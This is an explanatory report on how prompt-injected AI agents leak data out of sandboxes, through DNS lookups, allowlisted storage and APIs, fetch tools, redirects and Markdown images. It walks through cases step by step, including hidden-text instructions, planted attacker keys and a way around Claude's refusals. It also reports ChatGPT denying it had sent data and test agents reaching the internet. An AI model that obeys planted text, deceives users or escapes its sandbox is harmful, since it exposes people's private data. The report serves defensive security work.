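### What fits in a lookup

A domain name consists of labels separated by dots, and a label holds at most 63 characters. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a test in which the security company's researchers used up to 60 of them for data. They had to convert the data into characters that a name can contain. Their code, base64, spends four characters on every three bytes, so one lookup carries

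60 × 3/4 = 45 bytes.

A 40-character secret access key fits in a single lookup. A megabyte needs about 22,000 lookups at 45 bytes each. A whole name can run to about 250 characters, so an attacker could fill three labels in each name and send the megabyte in about 7,400 lookups.

The table shows how a limit of ten lookups a minute would affect an attacker who uses one label. The sizes of the bids and the summary are illustrative.

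| Stolen data | Size | Lookups | Time at ten a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret key | 40 bytes | 1 | None |
| Five bidders' names and prices | 150 bytes | 4 | Under half a minute |
| A one-page summary | 3,000 bytes | 67 | About 7 minutes |
| A large file | 1 megabyte | About 22,000 | About 37 hours |

A rate limit therefore protects large files but not a key, which leaks in the first lookup. A limit low enough to delay the five bids would also stop most legitimate work. The model can weaken the protection further by shortening the material before sending it. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) points out that an attacker doesn't need to steal whole documents when a prompt can ask for the conclusions. A long contract file might shrink to a one-page summary, which takes 67 lookups to send.

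Monitoring has the same problem. An alarm set to sound at thousands of lookups an hour would catch the megabyte but miss everything else in the table. AWS sells a more refined detector that compares lookups with known signatures of malicious traffic, according to its *Advanced DNS Protections*. This detector checks content, which an attacker can easily disguise, as Rahman and Kim's filter for outgoing requests showed. A single lookup also contains very little for a detector to compare.

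AWS's *How Resolver DNS Firewall works* explains that the same AWS firewall can work from a list of permitted domains. Such a list blocks the supplier's first lookup because supplier.example is not on it, regardless of the name's length or appearance. An operator can also run the list in a mode that logs lookups without blocking them. This helps to identify the names a task needs, but the key will have leaked by the time someone reads the log. The log shows which domain received the key and when, so the organisation knows to revoke it.

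### ChatGPT's code runtime

ChatGPT can write and run Python code, for instance to analyse an uploaded file. The code runs in a container on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI said this container could not make direct outbound requests. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that ordinary outbound connections did fail, but lookups of outside domain names worked.

The attack was a direct injection. A user pasted in a prompt, perhaps one advertised online as a way to get premium features for free, that told the model to send out a summary of each later message through name lookups. An attacker could also put the instructions into a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that anyone can configure and publish, so the user would not have to paste anything. Check Point built one that posed as a personal doctor. The researchers uploaded lab results containing a patient's name and asked for an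 interpretation. Their server received the name and the model's medical assessment. When they asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the data anywhere, it said it had not.

ChatGPT normally asks the user to confirm before a custom GPT sends data to an outside service, but it did not do so here. According to Check Point, the model treated the container as sealed, so it did not flag a lookup from inside it as a data transfer. If that is right, the false guarantee of isolation did more damage than the open resolver alone, because it also prevented the confirmation request.

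The researchers sent commands in the answers to lookups and received the results through the same channel, which let them control the container from outside. None of this passed through the conversation, so the model's safety checks never applied to it.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the problem internally, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026. Check Point published its account on 30 March. The researchers demonstrated the attack but did not measure how often it succeeded, so the case is evidence that the path existed but gives little indication of how reliably a model would have used it.

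### AgentCore's "Sandbox" mode

OpenAI's problem stayed private until it had a fix, but AWS's became public while customers were still exposed. AWS's Bedrock AgentCore runs AI agents for companies, and its Code Interpreter component executes the code those agents write. Customers choose one of three network modes. Public mode has full internet access, and VPC mode connects the interpreter to the customer's virtual private cloud (a private network inside AWS). AWS originally promised that Sandbox mode would provide "complete isolation with no external access".

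BeyondTrust reported on 1 September 2025 that code in Sandbox mode could look up public names. In the company's first test, a web request to the researchers' server failed, as it should have, but the server still received the lookup that preceded it. AWS reproduced the result within three days and asked for a fuller demonstration. The researchers then planted instructions in a spreadsheet file. An agent that read the file would write analysis code that also fetched commands through lookups and ran them. The researchers used this channel to read files from the company's AWS storage. The interpreter had legitimate access to that storage, and the default permissions in AWS's starter kit covered every storage bucket in the account.

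AWS deployed a fix on 1 November. On 17 November it told BeyondTrust that it had rolled the fix back "due to other factors" and was working on a more robust one. On 23 December it said it would not fix the behaviour and would change the documentation instead. BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw on 16 March 2026, and AWS closed the channel on 15 April.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the same flaw independently and reported it on 17 November 2025, the day BeyondTrust learned of the rollback. Its researchers noticed that the interpreter's internal settings contained an address in Amazon's storage service, apparently for uploading logs. Reaching that address requires a name lookup, so the sandbox could not be as isolated as AWS described. They successfully looked up google.com, then looked up a name under their own domain that began with a made-up secret,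 and their server logged it at once. As with ChatGPT, the promise of isolation weakened another defence. Unit 42 observed that customers who trust the word "sandbox" often give the interpreter permissions that they would never give to one with open internet access.

AWS publicly called the behaviour expected, though it rated the finding's severity 7.5 out of 10. It argued that Sandbox mode needs name lookups to reach Amazon's storage service. That explains why the sandbox resolved some names, but not why it resolved every name on the internet. A test after the fix shows that reaching storage never required this. Gebala (2026), in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore*, ran the same script in all three modes on 26 April. In Sandbox mode, the names of AWS services still resolved and the code could still connect to the storage service, but lookups of google.com and github.com failed.

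Gebala dates the fix earlier than BeyondTrust does. He writes that AWS had already tightened Sandbox mode when Unit 42 published on 7 April, and suggests that Unit 42 may have described Public mode under an older label. He ran his own test eleven days after BeyondTrust's date for the fix, so it cannot show whether the fix came earlier. His suggestion about Public mode is implausible because AWS reproduced BeyondTrust's result in Sandbox mode in September 2025.

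The perimeter had a gap at the resolver, and the April repair closed it by restricting which names could be looked up, without changing the model. This supports a narrower conclusion than that of Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of the security company Acalvio, who says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* that perimeter controls are "architecturally insufficient" for agents that execute code. AWS had also described the product incorrectly, but had corrected the description by the time BeyondTrust disclosed the flaw in March. The wording in AWS's *Resource management* documentation is now "limited external network access to AWS services".

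### VPC mode needs its own name filter

While Sandbox mode still had the leak, AWS directed customers who wanted complete isolation to VPC mode. A customer who switched to VPC mode and changed nothing else would still have had the leak.

Gebala tested this in a private network with no route to the internet. Every attempt to connect to an outside address timed out, but google.com still resolved because lookups went to AWS's built-in resolver, which answers for any public name even when the network has no internet connection. He then added AWS's DNS firewall, with one rule that allowed names ending in amazonaws.com and another that refused all others. When he reran the same code, the lookup of google.com failed and the connection to the AWS service the agent needed still worked.

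His test alone does not prove that a lookup left AWS, because he did not set up a server to receive stolen data and a resolver may answer for a name as popular as google.com from its cache. But Unit 42 had shown lookups from AWS's resolver reaching a server Unit 42 controlled, and AWS advised Unit 42 to combine VPC mode with the DNS firewall to prevent this kind of theft. VPC mode lets customers control lookups, but they have to set up those controls themselves.

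Automated compliance checks may not catch the omission. AWS's *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check* describes a rule that flags any custom interpreter in Public or Sandbox mode. The rule covers only the mode, so an interpreter in a private network with an unfiltered resolver passes. Since April, it has been easier to leak data through lookups from that interpreter than from one in Sandbox mode, which fails the check.

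A network with a name filter still needs an ordinary firewall. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design, notes that the DNS firewall cannot stop a program from connecting directly to a numeric address, because that involves no lookup. Gebala's network needed both the absence of an internet route to stop connections and the filter to stop lookups.

### When the filter itself is at fault

In the AWS and OpenAI cases, nobody had put a filter on the path that leaked. Vercel Sandbox, from the web hosting company Vercel, runs agents' code in virtual machines and applies one domain policy to both connections and name lookups, according to Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. In another announcement, Vercel warned that an agent needs "only one network path" that the designers overlooked. The company offered hackers up to $1 million to break the product in a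 challenge that closed on 1 September 2026.

Six weeks later, the security start-up AIR published such a path. Smalley (2026) reports in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* that AIR found a flaw in the sandbox's network filtering involving digital certificates, the files computers use to prove their identity. Code in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server, which would contact the attacker's machine while handling the certificate and pass on the data. The filter did not block this because the sandbox communicated only with an approved destination.

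AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman called the leak very hard to patch and said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix it. He had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out. He also thought the flaw had existed for a long time, so it was probably there throughout the hacking challenge. A bounty that finds no flaw is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

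A fault in Docker Sandboxes was easier to fix. The product keeps access keys outside the virtual machine, and a proxy adds them to requests for approved services. According to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*, Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that the proxy did not properly restrict keys to the destinations the developer had approved. A change to a third-party add-on could send a key elsewhere without a new approval request. Docker released a patch on 30 November 2026.

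The two faults need different fixes. Docker's filter failed to apply its own rule, and a program that checks each key against its approved destination can correct that. Vercel's filter applied its rule to the connection it could observe, but the leak happened beyond that connection. To block the leak, Vercel has to keep the certificate from reaching the approved server or persuade that server's operator to handle certificates differently, which Vercel can't control.

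### Lampson's confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how to run a service program on a customer's private data, when somebody else wrote the program, so that it cannot pass the data to anyone except the customer. An agent that has read a stranger's text presents the same problem, since the stranger may now control what it does with the data.

Lampson divided possible leaks into three groups. Storage channels are files and messages the program leaves where someone else can read them. Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services, which can hide information in the amount charged. Covert channels are not intended to carry information at all. His example was the program's effect on system load, which another program on the same machine can measure.

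Security engineers now use "covert channel" more broadly, for any path its designers did not intend for communication, so the term covers DNS tunnelling. In Lampson's terms, a lookup is closer to the bill, because the system sends the name outward on purpose and the attacker exploits the freedom to choose which name. An operator can remove that freedom with a list of permitted names, but cannot stop a running program from using the processor that way.

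His strictest solution was total isolation, where a confined program calls no other program. Few useful agents could work that way. His more practical rule was that any program a confined program calls must be either trustworthy or confined too. AgentCore broke this rule by letting confined code call an unconfined resolver, and Vercel Sandbox broke it by allowing access to an approved server that could contact the attacker. The rule covers both failures better than a list of forbidden protocols would, because applying it means checking what each permitted program or server can reach.

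Truly covert channels are harder to block. Lampson suggested making the program's visible behaviour conform to a pattern the customer sets in advance, for instance by slowing the program down. He accepted that this could be inefficient. For customers who could tolerate some leakage, he proposed a more efficient alternative, limiting how much information such a channel can carry.

| Path | What an operator can do |
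|---|---|
| Lookups of arbitrary outside names | Close it, by refusing all names that the task does not need |
| Connections to numeric addresses | Close it, with a firewall that denies them by default |
| An approved server that contacts others | Close it by removing the server, or narrow it by restricting what the agent may send there |
| Choice and timing of permitted requests | Narrow it, with fewer destinations and a fixed pace |
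| Load on shared hardware | Narrow it, or close it towards other customers with a dedicated machine |

If the assistant may look up only eight names, each lookup conveys 3 bits (8 = 2³), compared with 360 bits in a 45-byte lookup. At ten lookups a minute, a megabyte would take about 2.7 million lookups, or roughly six months. A 40-byte key contains 320 bits and would take 107 lookups, so it could still leak within eleven minutes, but only to someone who can observe the sequence of lookups, such as the operator of the resolver. The supplier cannot observe the sequence, since none of the eight names leads to its server.

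For most organisations, then, who could receive the signal matters more than how much data it could still carry. An attacker can use timing and load only if they are on the same hardware or can watch the network, which rules out a stranger who sends a document and waits. Organisations that expect an attacker with that access may disconnect the machine altogether, though even a disconnected computer gives off physical signals that a nearby receiver can pick up.

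### What "no network access" has to include

The phrase has misled people mainly because it described only web traffic. For the claim to be true of an agent, an organisation has to ensure all of the following:

- The agent cannot connect to any outside machine, whether by name or by numeric address.
- It cannot look up outside names. Either it has no resolver, or the resolver answers only for names inside the private network and sends no other question onward. The strictest setting in Vercel's sandbox denies all outbound access "including DNS".
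- No service that the agent can call will contact the outside on its behalf. This applies to resolvers and proxies as well as to storage and log collectors.
- The limits cover the agent's fetch tool and tool servers as well as the code it runs.
- An empty allowlist blocks everything. The documentation for Anthropic's sandbox software promised this at a time when the code treated an empty list as permission to reach any host.

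A test also has to check what arrives outside the sandbox. BeyondTrust's researchers found the leak by watching an outside server. Had they checked only whether their web request failed inside the sandbox, they would have concluded that the isolation worked. An organisation can run the same test with a domain it owns and a harmless marker in place of a secret. It should repeat the test after every update, since AWS's first fix disappeared within about two weeks.

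An agent that needs even one outside service does not meet this definition and is more accurately described as having "limited access." Code in AgentCore's repaired Sandbox mode can still connect to Amazon's storage service, where the manufacturer keeps its files and the supplier can also open an account.

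## Leaks through destinations on the allowlist

An allowlist compares only names, so if the manufacturer permits the storage service's domain to let its assistant open company files, the same entry covers the supplier's account there. A proxy that checks hostnames can't distinguish uploads to the two accounts, so the supplier can receive the data without running its own server or using a trick with name lookups.

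An allowlist entry lets an agent use every function available at that destination, with any account there. An agent allowed to contact a code host to read a library can also create repositories, file bug reports and publish text on it. Anthropic began to think of an allowlist entry this way, as a "capability grant", after a leak from Claude Cowork.

### The attacker's key in Claude Cowork

Cowork's virtual machine can reach only a short list of domains. The list includes api.anthropic.com, the address of Anthropic's models, because the product can't work without it. The same address also hosts a Files API, which customers use to upload documents to their accounts. The access key in each request determines which account receives the file.

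Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the following attack:

1. A user gives Cowork a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploads a Word document found online. It poses as a Skill (a file of instructions for a particular kind of task) and hides further instructions in white one-point type.
3. The user asks Cowork to analyse the folder with the Skill.
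4. The hidden text tells the model to send the largest file it can find to the Files API, and supplies the attacker's own access key.
5. The proxy finds api.anthropic.com on its list and lets the request through.
6. The file arrives in the attacker's Anthropic account, where the attacker can ask Claude questions about it.

Cowork never asked for approval. The stolen file, a loan estimate, contained financial figures and partial Social Security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but in a second test with a malicious integration guide, Opus 4.5 also sent customer records to an attacker's account.

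The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found the same flaw in Claude's chat product in October 2025. Despite its name, the default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed api.anthropic.com, which was the first entry on its list. *Claude Pirate*, his post on Embrace The Red, describes an attack that saved the user's last chat to a file and uploaded it with the attacker's key. The Files API accepts up to 30 megabytes at once. Moving that much by DNS tunnelling, at 45 bytes per name lookup, would need about 670,000 lookups and take about 46 days at ten lookups a minute.

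Claude often refused to follow Rehberger's planted text, apparently because a readable access key looked suspicious. Encoding the key did not reliably prevent refusals, but surrounding it with harmless code, such as lines that print a greeting, did.

Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour as a model safety issue and therefore out of scope, then acknowledged five days later that it should not have done so. A model safety issue calls for better training, but Rehberger thought the fault lay in the default network rules. He suggested that the sandbox should let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The vulnerability was still unfixed when Cowork launched.

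Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork works much as he suggested. A proxy inside the virtual machine decrypts traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that session, so it rejects the attacker's key. If the planted text tells the model to use the session's token instead, the file goes to the user's own account, where the attacker can't read it. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch a web address, because the model could put the data in that address and the servers would send it to the attacker.

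The check has to run on the user's side because Anthropic's servers receive a well-formed request with a valid key, and nothing in it shows that it came from a victim's machine. A log of outbound connections helps less here than it does against an unknown domain, since it shows only a successful call to a permitted host. A useful log would also record whose key the request carried.

Anthropic's proxy enforced its rule correctly, and a better-tested proxy with the same rule would also have let the files through. Anthropic is therefore only partly right to conclude that custom-built software is often the weakest part of a system because its proxy failed and the virtual machine did not.

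### Services where anyone can open an account

Cloud storage is a convenient place for stolen data because large companies rent it out under their own trusted domain names. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a 2025 attack on ChatGPT accounts connected to Google Drive. The attacker hid text in a document, telling the model that a developer was racing to meet a deadline and asking it to find access keys in the Drive and put them in the address of an image that the user's browser would then request.

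Zenity first pointed the image at a general-purpose service for recording web requests. OpenAI's software checks image addresses before ChatGPT displays them, and it rejected that address. But it accepted an address in Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's file hosting service, where the researchers had an account. Azure can log every request for a stored file, including anything added to the end of the address, so the keys appeared in the researchers' log.

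A service that accepts free text can also carry data out if an outsider can read the text. Suppose the manufacturer gives suppliers a login to a bidding portal and lets the assistant post comments there. A supplier could plant text to make the assistant post rivals' prices as a comment on that supplier's own bid. Attackers could do the same with tickets in a public issue tracker or notes that customers can read in their own records, and an insider could use an internal wiki.

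Chat services can leak text even when the attacker can't read the conversation, because many messaging apps load the page behind a link to display a preview. TechNadu's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* covers PromptArmor's finding, published in February 2026, that planted text can make an agent post a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address. The preview request delivers the data before anyone clicks, though the agent itself contacts only the chat service. PromptArmor wants the platforms to let developers turn off previews for messages that an AI writes.

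A short message can leak a large file if it contains a download link. Microsoft's OneDrive file storage can create links that work without a login. Willison pointed out in May 2026 that an attacker who obtains such a link through prompt injection can download the file directly.

Code hosts store both files and free text, and anyone can read their public pages. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code's sandbox that allowing a broad domain such as github.com may permit exfiltration. An attacker doesn't need to plant a key, because an agent can publish private code with the user's own login, as the GitHub connector in Willison's example could.

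Package registries, which distribute software libraries, also accept uploads. The npm registry for JavaScript uses the same hostname for uploads and downloads, so an agent that can install a package can also publish one if the planted text supplies a login. PyPI, the Python registry, takes uploads at a separate hostname. An allowlist that names only PyPI's download hosts blocks uploads, but a wildcard for the whole domain allows them. Claude's "Package managers only" setting permitted npm, PyPI and GitHub, and Embrace The Red considered it quite possible that other entries on the list allowed similar attacks.

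### Lapsed domains, wildcards and redirects

An allowlist entry may be safe when someone adds it and dangerous a few years later. This happened with Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents that work on customer records. The security company Noma found the flaw, known as ForcedLeak, in 2025.

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature copies enquiries from a public web form into a company's customer database. According to Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the form's description field holds 42,000 characters, which leaves plenty of room for instructions. Noma submitted an enquiry that the agent would read when an employee asked about it. Willison (2025) reproduces its four numbered requests. The first three are for the number of leads, the colour that red and yellow make, and the leads' e-mail addresses. The fourth is for an image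 whose URL ends in those e-mail addresses.

Salesforce guarded against this with a content security policy, which tells the browser where a page may load images from. The policy still listed my-salesforce-cms.com, whose registration had expired. Noma registered the domain, and the browser would then send the e-mail addresses to a server that the policy allowed. Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, quotes Noma as saying that without a way past this policy the theft "would have been impossible".

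Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce fixed it on 8 September, about two weeks before the flaw became public. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Salesforce regained the domain and now checks the links in its agents' output against a list of trusted addresses. That fix is another allowlist, so it needs the upkeep that the old one lacked. Someone has to check regularly that each domain still belongs to its intended owner, and remove the domains that nobody uses.

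Other entries were unsafe from the start. PromptArmor made Google's Antigravity leak credentials even though its browser was restricted to a default list of domains. Willison (2025) notes that the list included webhook.site, where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. The default setting therefore allowed one of the simplest tools for collecting stolen data.

Wildcards cause similar trouble, because a company's domain can include subdomains where anyone can publish content. Willison's *Hacking Google Bard* describes a 2023 attack on Google's chatbot. Google allowed the chatbot to display images only from google.com and its subdomains, but anyone could publish a small program at script.google.com that recorded requests. Google said it fixed the problem.

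A redirect, in which a server tells a program to request a different address, can also lead away from a permitted host. Many websites have a page that forwards visitors to whatever address appears in the link. If one of these sites is on the allowlist, planted text can supply a link that begins at the permitted host and ends at the attacker's, with the stolen figures in the final part. A proxy that handles all the agent's traffic will block this, because the forwarded request needs a new connection to a name that is not on the list. A fetch tool that checks only the first address and then follows redirects itself will miss it. Lan and colleagues, whose attacker could use up to three redirects in a row, recommend checking the whole chain as well as keeping an allowlist.

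Leaks are harder to stop when a permitted server fetches the address itself. The agent's proxy never handles the server's request, so it can only block the function that triggers it, as Anthropic did with the request headers in Cowork.

### Fetch tools that ignore the list

PromptArmor's *Local models do not stop data exfiltration* classifies 20 flaws that the company found in AI products. Only two were in a sandbox's network controls, and three involved a tool that retrieves web addresses. The company chose the 20 itself, so the proportions mean little, but they fit the finding that Claude Code's own fetch tool ignores the sandbox's allowlist.

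Atlassian's assistant Rovo, which works across Jira task trackers and Confluence documents, is one of the three. Administrators can turn off web search for their whole organisation. According to PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, this leaves the tool that opens search results available, and that tool will open any address the agent composes.

PromptArmor had a user upload a document called "Backlog Guide" and ask Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. The document contained hidden instructions to add the contents of tickets and Confluence pages to a URL on the attacker's site and open it. Rovo did so without asking for approval. When the user reopened the chat later, it showed the suggested ticket updates and no sign of the theft. An administrator could not cut Rovo off from the web by turning off web search, which only changed how Rovo could find URLs.

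PromptArmor reported the flaw to Atlassian on 23 May 2026 and received a case number two days later, but Atlassian did not answer its two reminders. The flaw was still open when PromptArmor published its findings on 5 August. PromptArmor also reported that Rovo displays images from addresses the model writes, which gives data a second way out. According to The Hacker News (2026), another security firm, Varonis, independently made Rovo send data out by a different route. That route is closed, but the news site could not confirm a fix for the flaw PromptArmor reported.

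One remedy is to let a fetch tool open only addresses that it has received in full, so that the model can't add data to them. OpenAI introduced such a restriction in ChatGPT after earlier attacks. *ZombieAgent*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack that got past it. The attacker supplies a set of complete addresses, one for each character, and tells the model to open the ones that spell out the secret. In an example from BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*, sending the name "Zvika Doe" takes nine requests to addresses ending in /z, /v, /i and so on, with a dollar sign for the space. The restriction doesn't block these requests because ChatGPT never alters an address.

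With n prepared addresses, each request conveys log₂ n bits. Stealing a 40-character key drawn from 64 possible symbols takes 64 addresses and 40 requests of 6 bits each. Preparing one address for every pair of symbols (64² = 4,096) halves the requests to 20. A cap on pages per task would therefore slow the leak but not stop it. A domain allowlist would block the first request, because every prepared address is on the attacker's host. Radware reported the problem in September 2025, and OpenAI released a fix on 16 December.

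Some products have no allowlist. PromptArmor's *Attacker Takes Over Zoom AI*, also from August 2026, found that the environment in which ZoomMate, Zoom's AI assistant, runs code could make encrypted web requests to any host. The researchers found no setting that would let a user or administrator restrict these requests. This conflicts with PromptArmor's own guide for customers, which says that every major vendor offers some form of domain allowlist.

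In the attack, a user installed a malicious Skill for writing meeting reports, then asked for a report on the week's meetings. The Skill's code contacted the attacker's server every few seconds for commands, ran them, and returned the results. The attacker could take meeting transcripts, messages and data from connected services, while the user received a normal report. Pressing "stop" or closing Zoom didn't end the connection, because the code was running on Zoom's servers. PromptArmor says a hidden instruction in an e-mail could start the same attack.

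Zoom appears to have intended this open access, so PromptArmor had no malfunction to report and published its findings to warn users. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors vendors' AI products, and such warnings help it find customers. Still, a company that uses ZoomMate cannot apply this section's network rules to it and can only decide which data to connect to it.

### Checking the account, path and operation

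To tell the company's account from an attacker's, a rule has to check the part of the request that identifies the account. Services put this information in different places.

| Where the account appears | Example | What the rule has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Hostname | Azure Blob Storage | The exact hostname, with no wildcard |
| Path (the part of the address after the hostname) | A repository on GitHub | The start of the path |
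| Access key | Anthropic's Files API | The key or session token |
| Body of the request | GitHub's GraphQL interface, which takes all queries at one address | The contents of the query |

The proxy can apply the hostname rule without decrypting traffic, but it has to decrypt traffic to apply the other three. Each Azure customer's files are stored under a hostname that begins with the name of the customer's storage account, so a company can allow its own hostname and block Zenity's. A path rule would not have helped Cowork, because every customer uploads to the same path and only the key differs.

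**Account rules** block any work that needs a second login, such as collecting files from a client's storage. They also don't stop an agent from making data public through the company's own account, for example by creating a shared link to a private file. Anthropic advises anyone who gives an agent permissive credentials for an allowed domain to make sure the agent can't use that domain to exfiltrate data or trigger other network requests.

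Path rules break projects that need material from other paths on the same host. For example, installing a library fails if it downloads a component from a different repository. The rules also still allow writes to the permitted path, so data can leak if outsiders can read what is stored there.

**Operation rules** allow reading and block changes. In NVIDIA's *Write Your First Sandbox Network Policy*, a tutorial for its OpenShell sandbox software, an agent with a read-only policy can read code through GitHub's API but can't push code, comment or create issues. When it tries to create an issue, the proxy returns an error that names the refused operation. Data can still leave in the URL of a read request. This does little harm at GitHub, where the attacker can't read the server's logs, but an attacker who owns an Azure Blob Storage account can read that account's logs.

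### From a whole code host to two repositories

Suppose the manufacturer also has a programming agent that maintains its purchasing software. The agent needs to read two private repositories, parts-catalogue and price-tools. The company can tighten its GitHub rule in stages.

| Rule | What breaks | What the attacker can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Allow github.com | Nothing | Uploads to any account, with a planted key or the company's own |
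| Allow only GET requests to github.com | Cloning (downloading a repository with git), pushing and commenting | Very little, since data in an address reaches only GitHub |
| Allow git to download these two repositories | Pushing, and anything elsewhere on GitHub | The choice and timing of downloads |
| The same, with one read-only identity | Work under any other account | The same, but a mistake in the path rule now exposes less |

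The GET-only rule breaks cloning because git uses a POST request to download code. The type of request is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the agent is reading or writing, and a rule that allows only reading has to name the actual addresses:

- Only git may use the rule, and only to contact github.com.
- It may send GET requests to the address that lists the branches of parts-catalogue or price-tools.
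- It may send POST requests to the address from which git downloads either of them.
- The proxy removes any credential that the agent supplies and attaches a token that can read these two repositories and nothing else.

NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent* gives the first three parts for a single repository, plus one more address through which git pushes code. Leaving out that address makes the rule read-only. The identity check is added here because the tutorial has the user create a token that covers all their repositories.

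Other entries in the same sample policy are much broader. So that Python can install packages, the policy lets Python programs reach github.com and api.github.com, checking only the hostname. An agent that writes its own Python script could upload to any repository for which it has a key. The policy also lets several programs create issues and add comments through GraphQL. NVIDIA describes the policy as denying access to unlisted repositories, but the GraphQL rule checks only the type of operation, not the query body, which names the repository. As written, the rule appears to let the agent file an issue in an attacker's public repository. Claude Code and Node, which runs JavaScript, have full access to api.anthropic.com with no check on the key, as Cowork's code did before the fix. Before relying on a narrow rule, a company should search its policy for every other entry that covers the same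 host.

For writing these rules, NVIDIA suggests pasting the log entry for a refused request into a coding agent outside the sandbox and having a person review the rule it drafts. But the log also includes refused requests caused by planted text, so the reviewer has to notice when a draft rule would allow access to a repository that isn't the company's.

An agent that publishes code can have similarly narrow write access. In the web version of Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the sandbox holds only a limited credential. A proxy exchanges it for the user's real GitHub token and accepts pushes only to the branch the agent is working on. As a result, the agent can't update several branches in one session. If the repository is public, everyone can still see any secret the agent pushes to its branch.

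### Mirrors and cached pages

An organisation can also block the agent from the live service and have it download packages or repositories from a read-only mirror on the organisation's own network. The mirror doesn't accept uploads, so a planted npm login is useless. However, the agent can't publish, has to wait for the mirror to update before it gets new releases, and can't download packages that nobody has copied.

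Instructions planted in a package's documentation still get through, because the mirror copies them along with the code. Some mirrors also fetch a missing package on request, which sends the requested name to the public registry. An agent could put data in that name, although the data would reach the registry's operator rather than the supplier. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, recounts how AI agents under test at OpenAI reached the open internet in 2026 through the package proxy that was their only permitted destination. A mirror therefore needs its own outbound limits. It doesn't need an internet connection if a separate machine fills it on a schedule.

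Cached content, such as the index behind Codex's default search, does the same for web pages. An attacker would learn nothing from a set of prepared addresses like Radware's. The agent can't read pages behind a login or anything newer than the index, so it can't do tasks such as checking today's prices. The company that runs the index still receives the words of each search, and planted text still enters the agent's context if the index has stored a page containing it.

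The protection disappears if the tool loads the live page whenever the cache has no copy, because an attacker can prepare addresses that nobody has visited.

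## Running the model on your own hardware

The manufacturer's allowlist has to include the model provider's address, however short the list becomes, and Claude Cowork leaked files through that address. A company can remove the entry by running the model itself, which requires an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. PromptArmor reports that more and more organisations are moving to local models to reduce their exposure.

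Running the model on your own hardware changes where it computes, and therefore who else handles the prompts. Prompt injection can still steal data through the model's output, because that output can go to the same places as before.

### What goes away with the provider

If the manufacturer installs an open-weight model on a server in its own building, the rival bids travel from the shared drive to the assistant and on to that server without leaving the company's network. No outside company holds the prompts, so they can't be stolen from a provider, and no provider's retention period applies. If the law requires the data to stay in one country, the company can comply by keeping the server there.

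Model calls also stay inside the company's network, so an attacker can't use them to send data out. The company no longer needs to allowlist the provider or run a decrypting proxy like the one that rejects an attacker's key in Cowork. An assistant that only compares documents on an internal drive can work with an empty allowlist. The company loses the provider's hosted search and code tools, which removes some traffic that its proxy could never check.

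In 2026, running a model on its own systems also helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, investigate a break-in to its servers by OpenAI's agents. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus wrongly classified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Forrester, a research firm, says Hugging Face then analysed more than 17,000 events in hours rather than days, and the stolen credentials stayed inside its environment.

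### The program that displays the answer

Ollama is a popular program for running models on one's own computer. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Unpatched Ollama Vulnerabilities* showed that its desktop app could leak documents even though the model ran locally. The user asked about an online guide that contained instructions in white one-point type. PromptArmor found three ways for those instructions to send data out without a click or an approval:

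- The web search tool opened an address that the model had composed, with text from the user's uploaded documents at the end.
- The app loaded images from addresses in the model's answer.
- The app treated HTML, the code of web pages, as part of the page it was displaying, and loaded outside elements that the HTML named.

The last fault also let the model write an HTML element that covered the entire app with the attacker's website, which could then ask the user for a password. Closing and reopening Ollama did not remove the element. This attack works even if the model has no access to anything secret, because the user enters the password.

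The image path is the most common of the three, and it is the easiest to underestimate on a private network. Chat models format their answers in Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation marks for headings, links and images. An image consists of a label and a web address, and the program displaying the answer has to request that address to get the picture. In the purchasing example, the leak would go like this:

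1. The supplier's hidden paragraph tells the model to finish its summary with a small logo from the supplier's server, and to put the rival prices at the end of the logo's address.
2. The model writes the summary and one extra line of Markdown. It calls no tool.
3. The model's server sends this text across the company network to the employee's browser.
4. The browser requests the logo, and the request contains the prices.
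5. The supplier's server logs the address. It can return a transparent image, so the employee notices nothing.

The request starts on the employee's laptop, so the leak works even if the model's server has no route to the internet. The company firewall records what looks like an employee visiting a website.

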